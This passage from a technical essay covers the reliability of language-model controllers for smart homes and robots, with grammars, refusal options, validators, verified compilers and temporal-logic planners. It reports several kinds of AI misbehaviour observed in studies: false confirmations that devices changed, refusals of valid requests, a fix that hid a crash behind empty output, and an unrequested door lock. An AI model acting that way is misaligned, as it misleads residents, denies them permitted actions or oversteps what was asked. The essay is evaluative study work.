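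The nine open-weight models used that option much less and still invented reactions in 60 to 100 percent of trials. Usman then used a mask to enforce the form on five of them. In 203 outputs, they never chose "insufficient evidence" for any of the three fields that described the reaction. They chose it 12 times for a fourth field, about how controversial the post was, so the mask wasn't blocking it. These questions are very different from device commands, but the models are small enough to fit on a home hub.

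The experiment also shows a risk of the mask. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. A mask would have made that refusal impossible to write, whereas a validator that checked the finished text would reject it and the controller would take no action.

Lee measured the effect on tool calls more directly. Three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, had to choose one of ten tools or answer "None". The test used 200 requests that one of the tools could handle and 200 that none could, in English and Korean. The grammar contained the ten names and "None", so declining was always possible. Compared with unconstrained output, the grammar improved the choice of tool for every model in both languages. But it significantly reduced the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six model-language pairs, by up to 29.5 percentage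 points, and didn't significantly raise it in any.

Part of that loss came from cutting answers off after one line, which people usually do when they apply a grammar. For the smallest model in Korean, the cut-off alone lowered the score by 20 points, and the mask then restored 19.5. Lee examined 698 cases in which the mask turned a wrong answer into a correct "None", and in 545 of them the earlier output had contained no readable answer. The mask had made the output readable, but this is not evidence that the models had become better at deciding when to act. An engineer who adds a grammar to a small model should therefore test it on requests it ought to decline, because a test with only valid commands would show an improvement.

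### Requests that a home can't carry out

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built *HomeBench*, such a test for homes. It contains over 170,000 instructions for 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. Many of the instructions name a device that the home doesn't have or a function that the device lacks, and the correct output is then "error_input". Some instructions contain several requests, some or all of which may be impossible.

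The table gives the percentage of instructions that a model handled completely correctly. The second figure in each pair is the result with four worked examples in the prompt.

| Type of instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid request | 30 / 67 | 47 / 74 | 28 / 84 |
| One invalid request | 0 / 14 | 79 / 87 | 45 / 88 |
| Several requests, all invalid | 0 / 0 | 0 / 62 | 0 / 64 |
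| Several requests, some invalid | 0 / 0.5 | 2 / 23 | 0.2 / 38 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones should do better. The zeros in the third row also reflect strict scoring, in which one mistake fails the whole instruction. GPT-4o scored 55 percent there on a measure that gives credit for each part. *Trail*, which reuses the data, dropped about 8 percent of the single and combined requests in its test set because their answer keys were inconsistent, so some of the recorded failures may be errors in the key.

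GPT-4o's entries in the first two columns need to be read together, because a controller that refused every request would score 100 percent on invalid requests and be useless. Without examples, GPT-4o handled 79 percent of single invalid requests correctly but only 47 percent of valid ones.

Li and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors into three types, which can overlap within one instruction. About 34 percent were format errors that a grammar would prevent, such as quotation marks around a setting. About 28 percent were refusals of valid requests. In one case, the model declined to set a bedroom light to 50 percent, apparently because the light was off. A grammar would permit this refusal. In the largest group, at 43 percent, the model overlooked something in the description of the home. For example, it sent a command to an air purifier in a storage room that had none.

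A grammar built from the home's device list would block the command to the missing purifier, but the result could be worse than the original error. In an example from *Trail*, a resident asks for the bedroom air conditioning in a home that has none. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote a command for the missing device, which would have done nothing. Two smaller models wrote valid commands that would have set the living-room thermostat, one to 24 °C and the other to 26 °C. When a grammar blocks the harmless invalid command, its probability goes to the remaining options, and if "refuse" isn't among them or has little probability, another device gets the command.

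A refusal can also be wrong in its details. *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a newer test for home agents, counts a refusal as correct only if the agent gives the right reason and doesn't claim that anything in the home has changed. The second condition would catch false confirmations like the one Gemini gave on smartwatches.

### Choosing room, device and operation in turn

*Trail* describes a controller that selects commands with a decision model, which scores a list of options instead of generating tokens. For "dim the living room light to 40 percent", the model first chooses a room, then a device in that room, then an operation that the device supports. The options come from the home's current device list, so the result is always an operation that a device in the home supports.

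Ordinary code handles most of the numbers. It reads "40" from the request and computes "2 degrees cooler" from the current temperature. The model chooses a value only when the request is vague. The controller rejects any value outside the device's range, so a request for 150 percent doesn't become 15.

At each of the three steps, the options also include "none". The controller follows the best real option even if "none" scores higher, but it keeps the original probabilities and multiplies them:

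$$c = p(\text{room}) \times p(\text{device} \mid \text{room}) \times p(\text{operation} \mid \text{room}, \text{device})$$

The controller refuses if the confidence $c$ (not the weight used earlier to correct the mask) is below 0.27. Suppose that, in the request about the front door, the model is certain of the room and the device, and "none" takes the place of the question. "Unlock" still has a probability of 0.12, so the controller refuses. If the software had renormalised first, that probability would have been 0.60 and the controller would have unlocked the door.

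The threshold of 0.27 gave good results on validation requests as a whole, but it seems too low for a lock. If "unlock" scored 0.28 and "none" 0.72, the door would open. An engineer could set a separate threshold for each operation, low for lamps and high for unlocking doors.

The researchers compared their controller with Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size that they had trained to write whole commands. On 14,166 requests in familiar homes, the controller got 86.2 percent exactly right and the trained model got 89.7 percent. On about 2,000 requests where the home, its description or the available commands had changed, the controller got 85.3 percent and the trained model got 69.8 percent. The differences were largest on two kinds of request. When the change depended on the current state, as in "2 degrees cooler", the controller got 99.5 percent and the trained model 47.0 percent. When information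 was missing and the correct answer was to refuse, the controller got 88.5 percent and the trained model 24.5 percent. The controller was also faster in familiar homes, with a median time of 0.17 seconds compared with 0.53 seconds for the trained model.

Both models had seen refusals in training, so the gap suggests that the repeated "none" option and the threshold matter. In completely new homes, though, the two were nearly equal at 68.5 and 67.0 percent. Requests that stated only a goal, such as "it is too bright in the kitchen", were also hard for the controller, which got 70.3 percent right. Its design rules out commands that the home can't execute, so every mistake is either a wrong refusal or a valid command that doesn't fit the request.

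### Valid output and correct output

In *LocalIntent*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a valid output is also correct. Their system uses small local models to control a building, and a request can have four possible outcomes. "Turn on the meeting-room lights" should produce an immediate command. Adding "whenever occupancy is detected" turns the request into a rule that the system stores. The system should ask a clarifying question if a request is incomplete and reject a request it doesn't support.

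LocalIntent validates the model's finished text instead of masking tokens. The first call to the model classifies the request as being for a rule or for something else, and the second writes the output from a prompt that describes the permitted forms. A validator then checks the text's structure, device names and value ranges, and whether its actions are supported. The system doesn't pass on output that fails. One version gives the model a second attempt with a description of the error.

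The researchers tested four Gemma and Qwen models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on two sets of requests. The first set had 101 requests: 54 commands, 31 requests that needed clarification and 16 that the system should reject. The second had 54 requests for rules. They compared LocalIntent with a simpler two-step prompt and averaged the results over the four models.

| | Simpler prompt | LocalIntent |
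|---|---|---|
| **101 ordinary requests** | | |
| Correct decision on whether to clarify | 57.9% | 62.1% |
| Correct action and parameters | 30.7% | 42.8% |
| **54 requests for rules** | | |
| Output is a rule | 49.1% | 98.6% |
| Correct trigger sensor, device and action | 26.4% | 80.6% |
| Correct full trigger, action and parameters | 5.6% | 44.9% |

For the ordinary requests, compliance with the format was close to 100 percent in most cases, but fewer than half of the outputs had the right action and parameters. For the rules, nearly every output had the right form, and four in five had the right sensor, device and action, but more than half had an error in the threshold, the comparison or the values. For example, a rule that turns on a fan when the temperature is at or below 26 °C, instead of at or above it, is well formed but would cool a room that is already cold.

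Some of these errors may be acceptable alternatives, because a request can have more than one sensible rule. The marking allowed a temperature setting to differ by one degree, but it required a rule's trigger to match the reference exactly. But accuracy on new requests could be lower, because some examples in the prompts resembled the test requests. Each model answered each request once, with its default random sampling, so the results don't show how often an answer would change if the request were repeated. The largest model took an average of 22 seconds to answer an ordinary request on a laptop.

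The validator accepted 511 of LocalIntent's 620 outputs, but 277 of those failed at least one comparison with the reference answer. The second attempt made 27 more outputs correct in action and parameters across both sets. Liu and colleagues leave constrained decoding for future work. Constraining decoding with a mask based on the validator's rules could have prevented most of the 109 rejected outputs, though it might have turned some of them into valid but unwanted commands. The mask would have allowed all 277 accepted outputs that failed a comparison, because they already followed the rules.

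## Compiling an instruction into a checked program

A validator that checks only whether a command is well formed can accept one that doesn't match the request. A compiler has to meet a stronger requirement. It translates a program from one formal language, the source, into another, the target, and is supposed to preserve the program's meaning. A few compilers have been mathematically proved to do so. The best known is CompCert, which compiles the programming language C for software that lives depend on.

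Engineers have tried to bring some of this assurance to robots and homes. In an intent-to-command compiler, a language model turns a request into a short formal program, and ordinary code translates that program into device commands. The compiler's guarantees depend on which part of the translation someone has checked.

### What a verified compiler promises

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, begins with the strictest condition, under which a source program $S$ and its compiled version $C$ have exactly the same behaviours:

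$$\forall B,\; S \Downarrow B \iff C \Downarrow B$$

Here $S \Downarrow B$ means that $S$ can run with the observable behaviour $B$. Leroy rejects this condition as too strong. The C language leaves the order of some calculations open, so a source program can have several permitted behaviours, and the compiler may pick one of them. The compiled program then has fewer behaviours than the source, and nothing has gone wrong. Leroy therefore relaxes the condition:

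$$S \text{ safe} \implies (\forall B,\; C \Downarrow B \implies S \Downarrow B)$$

"Safe" here means only that the source program never performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of a list. If the source is safe, the compiled version can do only what the source allows. Computer scientists call this relation refinement.

Under this definition, whether a compiled program is correct doesn't depend on whether it is deterministic. If a source program for "some light, please" allows either the hall lamp or the desk lamp, a compiled program that always lights the hall lamp is a correct refinement, and so is one that picks a lamp at random each evening. A program that turns on the heater is incorrect, even if it does so every time.

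Refinement also preserves safety requirements, because removing possible runs never breaks a trace property.

Determinism does make the proof easier. Leroy works with languages in which a program has only one behaviour for given inputs, so he only has to show that the compiled program reproduces that behaviour. The proof can then follow the source program step by step.

The guarantee covers a program's observable behaviour, which, according to CompCert's manual, includes its input and output operations and how it ends, but not its running time or memory use. A correctly compiled heater program could still send "off" too late. The proof covers about 90 percent of the compiler's algorithms and leaves out some early simplifications and the final assembling and linking. Even so, the manual quotes researchers who found more than 325 bugs in C compilers with random test programs, then tested a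 2011 version of CompCert for about six processor-years without finding a case where it produced wrong code.

Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program also counts as verified, although it is useless. Only testing can show whether a compiler accepts the programs people want to run.

### Why a language model isn't a compiler

An unreliable translator can still be part of a verified compiler. In an approach called translation validation, a separate program compares the source with the compiled code and accepts the code only if it can establish that it preserves the source's meaning. Leroy shows that if the validator has a correctness proof, the combination is as trustworthy as a verified compiler. A language model could be the translator, and the only harm from random sampling would be some rejected attempts.

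The validator needs an exact definition of what the source means, which exists for C but not for an instruction like "make it warmer".

*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (December 2025), an article by the software security company Trail of Bits, argues that compilers preserve meaning and language models don't. It treats determinism and the preservation of meaning as parts of one contract, but its main example shows that they are different properties. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each translated a C function that adds one to an integer into Python, and all three wrote the same code. In C, the integer has a maximum value and the result of exceeding it is undefined, whereas in Python it can keep growing. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning that all three models missed.

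The three models agreed exactly, so variation can't have caused the problem. The Python version is acceptable under Leroy's relaxed condition, which places no requirements on the translation once the source program has done something undefined. But CompCert's version of C defines the result of going past the maximum, and a number that keeps growing wouldn't match it. So whether the translation is correct depends on how the source language is defined. Trail of Bits adds that the original programmer may have relied on what one particular compiler did in this case, which can't be determined from the code alone.

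### From words to a warm or cold room

Suppose a resident says "turn the heating off when we leave". Getting from that instruction to a heater that is off takes three steps, and each can fail separately.

The model turns the words into a program by writing a rule that names a trigger and a heater. Ordinary software turns the program into commands by watching for the trigger and sending "off" to the heater at the right moment. The heater then receives the command, and its element cools.

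A proof like CompCert's can cover only the link from program to commands, where both sides are formal languages. The resident's meaning has no formal definition. An engineer can write a formal model of a heater, but the real heater may not match the model, for example because it is unplugged.

### A robot language with twelve commands

Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees*, describe a system called NRTrans. A language model translates a task into the Robot Skill Language, which has twelve commands. Eight of them move the robot or turn its camera, such as "forward" and "lookup". The others are "perceive", which maps the surroundings, "approach", "goto" and "grasp". For "grasp the bottle on the table", the model might write:

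```
approach table;
grasp bottle;
```

The language has no loops or conditions, so a task that repeats two movements four times becomes eight separate commands. A program that approaches a table and grasps a cup can't include an instruction for what to do if there is no cup.

The compiler splits the program into words and symbols, arranges them in a tree according to the grammar, and translates each command into a call to one of the robot's Python functions. It reports nine kinds of error. For example, it rejects "move 1.5" because "move" isn't a command, "forward table" because a distance must be a number, and "goto 1" because a position needs two coordinates.

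When the compiler finds an error, NRTrans adds a short message to the prompt, such as "keywords should be lowercase", and the model writes the program again. Chen and colleagues call this feedback-based fine-tuning, although the model's weights don't change.

They tested the system on 25 tasks for a robot called Tiago, ranging from "turn left 1 rad" to "grasp the bottle on the table and go back for me". They counted a program as successful if it compiled into a form the robot could run, and as accurate if it did the requested task. They did not consider the robot's location and pose when judging accuracy.

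| Model and prompt | Compiled at first attempt | Compiled after feedback | Did the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| GPT-4o without examples | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Gemma2-2b with examples | Not reported | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |

When GPT-4o had no examples, feedback nearly doubled the number of programs that compiled, to 23, but at least six of those didn't do what the user had asked. The paper doesn't report how many programs were accurate before feedback, so the results don't show whether the error messages improved the model's interpretation of the task or only its spelling and punctuation.

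The wording of the messages made a small difference. With the standard messages from ANTLR, the tool Chen and colleagues used to build the compiler, Gemma2-2b produced 22 programs that compiled and 16 that did the task, one fewer of each than with the simpler messages.

Revising a program until the error disappears can also hide a fault. In a case that Trail of Bits describes, a developer asked Claude to fix a crash in Vendetect, a tool that finds copied code. The revised version no longer crashed, but its output was empty. The cause of the crash was two files in the developer's data whose names differed only in a capital letter.

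The "correctness guarantees" in the paper's title cover only the form of the program. If a user asks for a left turn and the model writes "turnright 1", the program compiles. "turnleft 90" also compiles, although the tasks measure angles in radians and 90 radians is more than 14 full turns. None of the nine error types concerns the size of a number. Constrained decoding with the same grammar would enforce the same form without the repeated attempts. There is also no proof that the Python code matches the robot program, as there would be for CompCert, but each command becomes one function call, so an engineer can check this step by reading it.

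Chen and colleagues leave monitoring of the robot's surroundings to future work. A program containing the command "forward 5" compiles even if a wall is two metres ahead. Ruling out such a collision requires specifying where the robot may go, which other researchers do in temporal logic.

### ThingTalk and the confirmation sentence

Homes had a comparable language before large language models were common. Campagna, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Genie*, describe ThingTalk, the language of Stanford's open-source assistant Almond. Every program has the same form:

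$$s \Rightarrow q \Rightarrow a$$

The stream $s$ specifies when the program runs, the optional query $q$ fetches data, and the action $a$ acts on that data. In one example, the assistant sends a notification when the outdoor temperature drops below 60 °F. The program uses an "edge filter", which fires only when a condition changes from false to true, so the user gets one message instead of repeated messages throughout a cold night.

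ThingTalk gives every value a type, such as a temperature or a date, so ordinary code can reject a program that mixes types up. It also rewrites each program into a standard form, for instance by sorting the conditions. The aim is for sentences with the same meaning to get the same program, however the user words them (Lam, Campagna and colleagues, 2022, *ThingTalk*). This is stronger than semantic determinism for a single input, because it also covers different wordings. The standard form also made the model more accurate. Training it on programs with their parameters in random order lowered its accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points.

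On 1,480 validation sentences, 96 percent of the model's outputs were valid, correctly typed programs, but only about 68 percent were the right program. Accuracy was 77 percent when the same program, apart from details such as names, had appeared in training, and 30 percent when it hadn't. Current language models would probably do much better than this 2019 system, but type checking would still accept a valid program based on a misreading of the instruction.

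As another safeguard for that, ThingTalk software can turn the program back into an English sentence and ask the user to confirm it before anything runs. The user, who is the only one who knows what the request meant, can then check whether the program matches it. This works only if the sentence is generated from the program itself. If a language model paraphrased the original request instead, the sentence could sound right even though the program was wrong.

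Liu and colleagues point out that systems such as Almond mainly address how to build a program, not whether a request calls for one.

### Storing translated subtasks

*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, which keeps its translations for later use. Given the request "make the bedroom ready for sleep", the model first divides it into subtasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming a light. It then writes the device commands for each subtask, leaving blanks for values the user didn't give. Finally, it fills the blanks with values based on the user's past preferences, such as 20 °C.

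Before the commands reach real devices, IoTGPT runs them in a virtual copy of the home. If the log contains an error, the model revises the faulty part, for at most about three to five rounds. The user can then review the result, and IoTGPT stores any corrections in a memory along with the subtasks. When a later request resembles a stored one, IoTGPT reuses the stored commands instead of having the model write them again.

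Yu and colleagues tested this on 97 tasks in a simulated home with 26 devices, using four language models and switching off the user's review. Starting with an empty memory, IoTGPT completed up to 83.51 percent of tasks, depending on the model. They then reworded the tasks and reran them with a full memory, which raised the success rate by up to 18.31 percent. With GPT-4o, requests took about a third less time. A version of IoTGPT without memory did slightly worse on the reworded tasks than on the originals, so the improvement didn't come from easier wording.

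Memory makes the assistant more repeatable without fixing the model's sampling, because reused commands don't come from a new run of the model. But it can also make the assistant reuse the wrong command. IoTGPT finds similar requests by comparing numerical summaries of their text, and requests that differ in one important word, such as "lock" and "unlock", can have similar summaries.

The virtual home catches commands that devices would reject, but not valid commands that nobody asked for, which appeared in 8 to 22 percent of tasks with an empty memory. For "If there's no one at home, save energy", IoTGPT turned off the appliances and also locked a door. Yu and colleagues suggest that some users would want the door locked, but someone who had gone into the garden without a key would not. Once a user approves the command, or fails to notice it in the review, IoTGPT can reuse it from memory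 whenever the request recurs.

### Fixed fields and fixed checks

*SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler format. The model fills in three fields: whether the request needs clarification, a message for the user, and a list of device commands. Ordinary code ignores the message and checks that each command names an existing device, an action that device supports and a value within its range. Commands that pass these checks go to the device, and standing rules go to a rule engine, which regularly compares them with the state of the home.

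The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 1,000 Chinese examples and tested it on 2,000 requests in Chinese, English and French.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct format | 99.8% |
| Correct choice between acting, answering and clarifying | 86.8% |
| Correct device | 84.4% |
| Correct action and values | 85.1% |
| Request understood, as judged by another language model | 75.3% |

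The model almost always withheld commands when a request was irrelevant or named a missing device. Most of its errors were in requests it should have carried out. In a separate test on local hardware, 98 percent of outputs passed all the checks when the description of the home was short and 96 percent when it was longer. Wu and colleagues state that the pass rate measures whether an output is valid for the interface, not whether it fully matches the intended command.

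The three home systems and NRTrans check different parts of the path.

| System | Words to program | Program to commands | Commands to physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRTrans | No check | Grammar and number of parameters | No check |
| ThingTalk | User can confirm a sentence made from the program | Grammar and types | No check |
| IoTGPT | User can review the commands | Trial run in a virtual home | Simulated devices only |
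| SmartIntent | Model can ask for clarification | Device, action and range | Simulated devices only |

Where there is a model-independent check that the program matches the instruction, a person performs it. Wu and colleagues leave fuller validation of standing rules to future work. This gap matters more for standing rules than for single commands, because a rule acts repeatedly, often when nobody is watching.

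### Using the model once

The model writes a standing rule only once. *AskIt* (2023) describes a system that likewise asked a model to write a function for a programming task, tested the function on examples, and then ran it without the model. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, describes the main advantage as having a program that people can inspect, verify and reuse.

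Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, apply the idea to office work such as processing insurance requests. The model writes a function of 20 to 50 lines inside a template that engineers have already tested. Software then scans the function for security flaws, checks its syntax and types, runs it in isolation on test data, and compares its outputs with known correct answers. If it fails any of these stages, the model tries again with the error message.

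On 400 tasks that required choosing a function and its arguments, 384 programs passed. All 400 had passed the syntax and execution stages, so only the comparison with known answers caught the 16 failures. Without that comparison, those programs would have run without errors and returned wrong values, which Trooskens and colleagues call silent failures.

The programs that passed gave the same output every time, while calling Claude Opus 4.5 for each task at temperature zero was 95 percent reproducible. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens and a direct call took 552, so a program becomes cheaper than direct calls after about 17 uses, or about nine days for a heating rule that runs twice a day.

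On invoices, the same approach found only 20.3 percent of the key fields, such as dates and totals, when the programs relied on fixed text patterns and couldn't call a model. When the program called a model just to read each field, it found 80 percent, as many as the model did alone. The steps then ran in a fixed order, but the readings could vary. The same distinction would apply to a home system. "Turn the heating off at ten" can become a program that never needs the model again, whereas "turn it down if the baby sounds unhappy" needs some kind of model each time to interpret the sound.

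Trooskens and colleagues also assume that the user can describe the task accurately in a structured file. They call this the specification problem and say that getting the description right often takes several revisions. A resident who speaks one sentence provides much less information than such a file.

### When the stored program is wrong

*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) argues that validated code is free of hallucinations, since any remaining error is an ordinary programming error that somebody can find and fix. The point about finding and fixing errors is more useful than the claim about hallucinations. If the model misread the request when it wrote the code, the code repeats that mistake every time it runs.

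The trade can still be a good one. Suppose a model interprets a daily request afresh each time and gets it wrong on 5 percent of days, or about 18 days a year in every home. If the same model instead writes a program once, and 5 percent of homes get a wrong program that nobody corrects, the average is still about 18 days a year per home, but all the errors fall on one home in twenty. If residents notice and correct a wrong program after three days, the average drops to 0.15 days per home.

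That calculation depends on somebody noticing the fault. People will notice within days if a heater turns off at the wrong time every evening, but a rule that is wrong only when a guest stays overnight may look correct for months, and the guest may be the first to find the fault. When a single failure can cause serious harm, being able to prevent a second one easily is not enough. The resident or engineer therefore has to inspect the stored program before it runs, and test it in unusual situations as well as ordinary ones.

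IoTGPT can use one stored subtask in several requests, so a wrong air conditioner command in that subtask affects every request that uses it, and correcting the command once fixes them all.

A correct program can also become wrong without changing. If a third person moves in, a rule that tracks two phones no longer covers everyone in the household. IoTGPT leaves out stored subtasks whose devices have become unavailable, but this wouldn't catch the problem because a new resident doesn't make any device unavailable.

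### Who "we" are

Ana and Ben live with Ana's mother, Rosa. The home system knows whether Ana's and Ben's phones are in the house, but Rosa doesn't have a phone. Ana says "turn the heating off when we leave", and the model writes:

```
when ana_phone changes to away
do   turn off bedroom_heater
```

The model translated "we" as "I", so the program turns the heater off when Ana goes out, even if someone else is still home. The program compiles because the phone and the heater exist, "away" is a valid state, and the heater supports "off". It would also run without errors in a virtual home, and it does the same thing every time Ana goes out.

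Two other programs would compile just as easily, one that waits until both phones are away and one that waits until the house is empty. The table shows what each does to the heating while Ana is out.

| Who is at home | Ana's phone is away | Both phones are away | House is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Rosa | Off | On | On |
| Rosa | Off | Off | On |
| Nobody | Off | Off | Off |

A verified compiler would translate any of the three faithfully. The second program matches the most literal reading, since Ana may have meant herself and Ben. On a winter day, though, it leaves Rosa in an unheated bedroom. The third probably matches what Ana wants, but it needs a way to detect Rosa, and a motion sensor may report an empty room when she is asleep.

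SmartIntent's option to ask for clarification might not help, because its test cases for ambiguous requests involve several matching devices, such as two lamps in one room, while this instruction is unclear only about the people. Comparing the program's output with known answers would catch the error if those answers covered a day when Rosa stays home alone.

A confirmation sentence could also catch the misreading, but only if it names the data the program uses. "When you leave, I'll turn off the heating" is true of the faulty program, and Ana would probably approve it. "When Ana's phone leaves the house, the bedroom heater will turn off, even if other people are at home" exposes the mistake, which is that the program checks Ana's phone rather than the people she had in mind.

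Even after Ana confirms a rule, its effect depends on how the software runs it. Suppose she accepts the version with both phones, and Rosa, alone and cold, switches the heater back on by hand. With ThingTalk's edge filter, the rule fires only when the second phone leaves, so the heater stays on. SmartIntent's rule engine, as Wu and colleagues define it, sends the command whenever it checks the home and finds the condition true, so it would turn the heater off again at the next check.

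## Translating instructions into temporal logic before a robot moves

A robot program made of steps such as "forward 5" doesn't specify where the robot may or may not go, so a compiler can't check whether the journey is acceptable. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating such rules. A language model translates the instruction into a formula about the whole journey, and a separate program, the planner, works out the moves. The planner can prove that its plan satisfies the formula, but not that the formula matches what the person meant.

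### Two operators and one instruction

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of moments. It starts from facts that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", and extends them over time with operators. The operator **G** ("globally") means that something holds at every moment from now on. **F** ("finally") means that it holds at least once, now or later. For a run $\sigma$ and a moment $i$,

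$$\sigma, i \models \mathbf{G}\varphi \iff \sigma, k \models \varphi \text{ for every } k \ge i$$

$$\sigma, i \models \mathbf{F}\varphi \iff \sigma, k \models \varphi \text{ for some } k \ge i$$

Suppose a resident tells a wheeled robot in the hall, "Go to the kitchen, but keep off the stairs." With $\neg$ for "not" and $\wedge$ for "and", the formula is

$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{kitchen} \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{stairs}$$

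The second half is a safety property in the sense of Clarkson and Schneider, because being on the stairs even once violates it permanently. A robot that never leaves the hall satisfies the second half but not the first, which is a liveness property.

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, so an engineer can use it to state a safety requirement but not to require determinism itself. For example, a formula could require one particular route to the kitchen, but it could not let the robot take any route as long as it takes the same one every time.

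### From a formula to a plan

Software first converts the formula into an automaton that tracks progress. The example needs three states: "not there yet", "done" and "failed". Reaching the kitchen moves the automaton from "not there yet" to "done". Touching the stairs at any time moves it to "failed", which it cannot leave.

The planner then pairs every place on its map with every state of the automaton and searches for a path through the pairs. Suppose the shortest route to the kitchen crosses the foot of the stairs and a longer one goes through the living room. The short route passes through (stairs, failed), so the planner discards it. The long route goes from (hall, not there yet) to (living room, not there yet) to (kitchen, done), and the robot can then stay there. This plan satisfies the formula by construction.

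If someone closes the door between the living room and the kitchen and the map shows it, the search runs out of pairs without reaching "done". The map is finite and the search covers every pair that the robot can reach, so the planner can report that no acceptable plan exists. Whether the search finds a plan or shows that none exists, the result is proved only for the map and doesn't cover a staircase that the map leaves out.

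### Fifty-two commands for a robot dog

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, tested this approach on Spot, a four-legged robot. Their system, Lang2LTL, translates in three steps. Given "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank", it first picks out the two phrases that name places. It then matches each phrase to a landmark on the map by comparing numerical summaries of their meaning. Finally, it replaces the names with letters and translates "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into

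$$\mathbf{F}A \wedge (\neg A \;\mathbf{U}\; B)$$

The operator **U** ("until") requires the robot to stay away from A until it reaches B. Because the last step receives only letters, the same translation model works in any building or city.

The robot worked in two indoor spaces, each with eight landmarks. Lang2LTL correctly translated 52 commands, and the planner found plans for the 40 possible ones and aborted on the 12 impossible ones. Some of the impossible commands contradicted themselves, such as one to go to a desk exactly once and also at least twice. Others conflicted with the layout, such as one to find the kitchen counter while avoiding the doorway.

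The researchers compared Lang2LTL with Code as Policies, a method in which a language model writes Python code for the robot directly. Code as Policies produced acceptable behaviour on 23 of the 52 commands. But those 52 include only commands that Lang2LTL had translated correctly, and the paper's appendix lists six more that Lang2LTL got wrong. Counting the results in the appendix gives a fuller comparison, although it shows 24 acceptable results for Code as Policies on the 52 commands, one more than the main text reports.

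| Commands | Lang2LTL | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 40 possible | 40 | 17 |
| 12 impossible | 12 | 7 |
| 6 that Lang2LTL mistranslated | 0 | 2 |
| All 58 | 52 | 26 |

Lang2LTL still performed much better overall, but direct code generation handled paraphrases better, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Lang2LTL could handle "at least five times" but not "at least six times", which the generated code managed. The generated code also stopped correctly on seven of the 12 impossible commands, although it never explicitly identified them as impossible. These results date from 2023, and current models write much better code, so the gap between the two methods may now be smaller. If the formula is right, though, a planner's ability to prove that a command is impossible doesn't depend on the quality of the language model.

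If the map contains two Starbucks branches with the same description, Lang2LTL picks one at random. Always picking the same one would be deterministic, but it could be wrong every time. Liu and colleagues recommend asking the user.

### A solvable problem that nobody posed

A wrong formula can still be well formed. When Lang2LTL's fine-tuned translation models made mistakes, they most often produced a well-formed formula that matched none of the known types of instruction.

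Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, measured the gap between well formed and right on a related task. Instead of a temporal formula, the model had to write a problem file in PDDL, a language that many planners accept. The file lists the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced files that were

- readable by a parser in 96.1 percent of cases,
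- solvable by a planner in 94.4 percent,
- a correct description of the task in 24.8 percent.

One task in the benchmark starts with block 2 on top of block 3 and asks the robot to turn the stack upside down. If a model writes the goal as "block 2 is on block 3", the planner can still read the file and solve the problem, but it returns a plan with no moves because the goal already holds. That plan is provably correct for the goal as written, but it doesn't turn the stack upside down.

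To mark the answers, the researchers needed an exact test of whether two files describe the same task. Their program adds every fact that the stated goal implies, represents each file as a network of objects and facts, and checks whether the two networks match. Two files can therefore differ in wording, order and omitted detail and still count as equal. The program can prove that two files mean the same thing because both are written in a formal language. However, it needs a correct file to compare with, and nobody has one when a resident gives a new instruction.

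GPT-4o misunderstood the task less often than its 24.8 percent accuracy suggests. Many errors came from assigning objects types, such as "ball" or "room", that the supplied definitions didn't use. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers didn't count this mistake. The best result in the study was still only 34.2 percent, from a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B. Current models would probably do much better.

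### The right logic about the wrong object

Newer tests separate two parts of the translation, the logical form and the link between each phrase and an object in the robot's world. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with three simulated worlds. In the warehouse world, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become a search for wine_glass, and "long chair" means bench. NL2TL, one of the systems tested, produced the right logical form every time when the phrases had already been replaced with placeholders. When it had to do the whole translation, only 46 to 60 percent of its formulas were correct.

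The same group then proposed a better way of linking phrases to objects in *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from a list of everything the robot can do and every object it knows. A small model first chooses the action. Ordinary code then removes all objects of the wrong type, and the model chooses among the rest. The controller in *Trail* similarly chooses a room, a device and an operation in turn. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas.

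| System and measure | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL, logical form only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lang2LTL, with the right objects | 59.0 | 73.6 | 38.8 |
| GinSign, logical form only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GinSign, with the right objects | 93.4 | 98.3 | 95.0 |

These scores don't measure progress since *Planetarium*, because translating one sentence is easier than describing a whole scene, which can take over 80 facts. The sentences also come from only 43 templates, and GinSign's model trained on the same three worlds used in the test. When the researchers left one world out of the training, the F1 score for choosing objects fell to between 61 and 73 percent in that world and stayed close to 100 percent in the other two. F1 accounts for both missed and mistaken choices. Every home is new to a robot trained elsewhere, so the lower scores are probably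 a better guide to how it will perform there at first.

### Asking for help when the samples disagree

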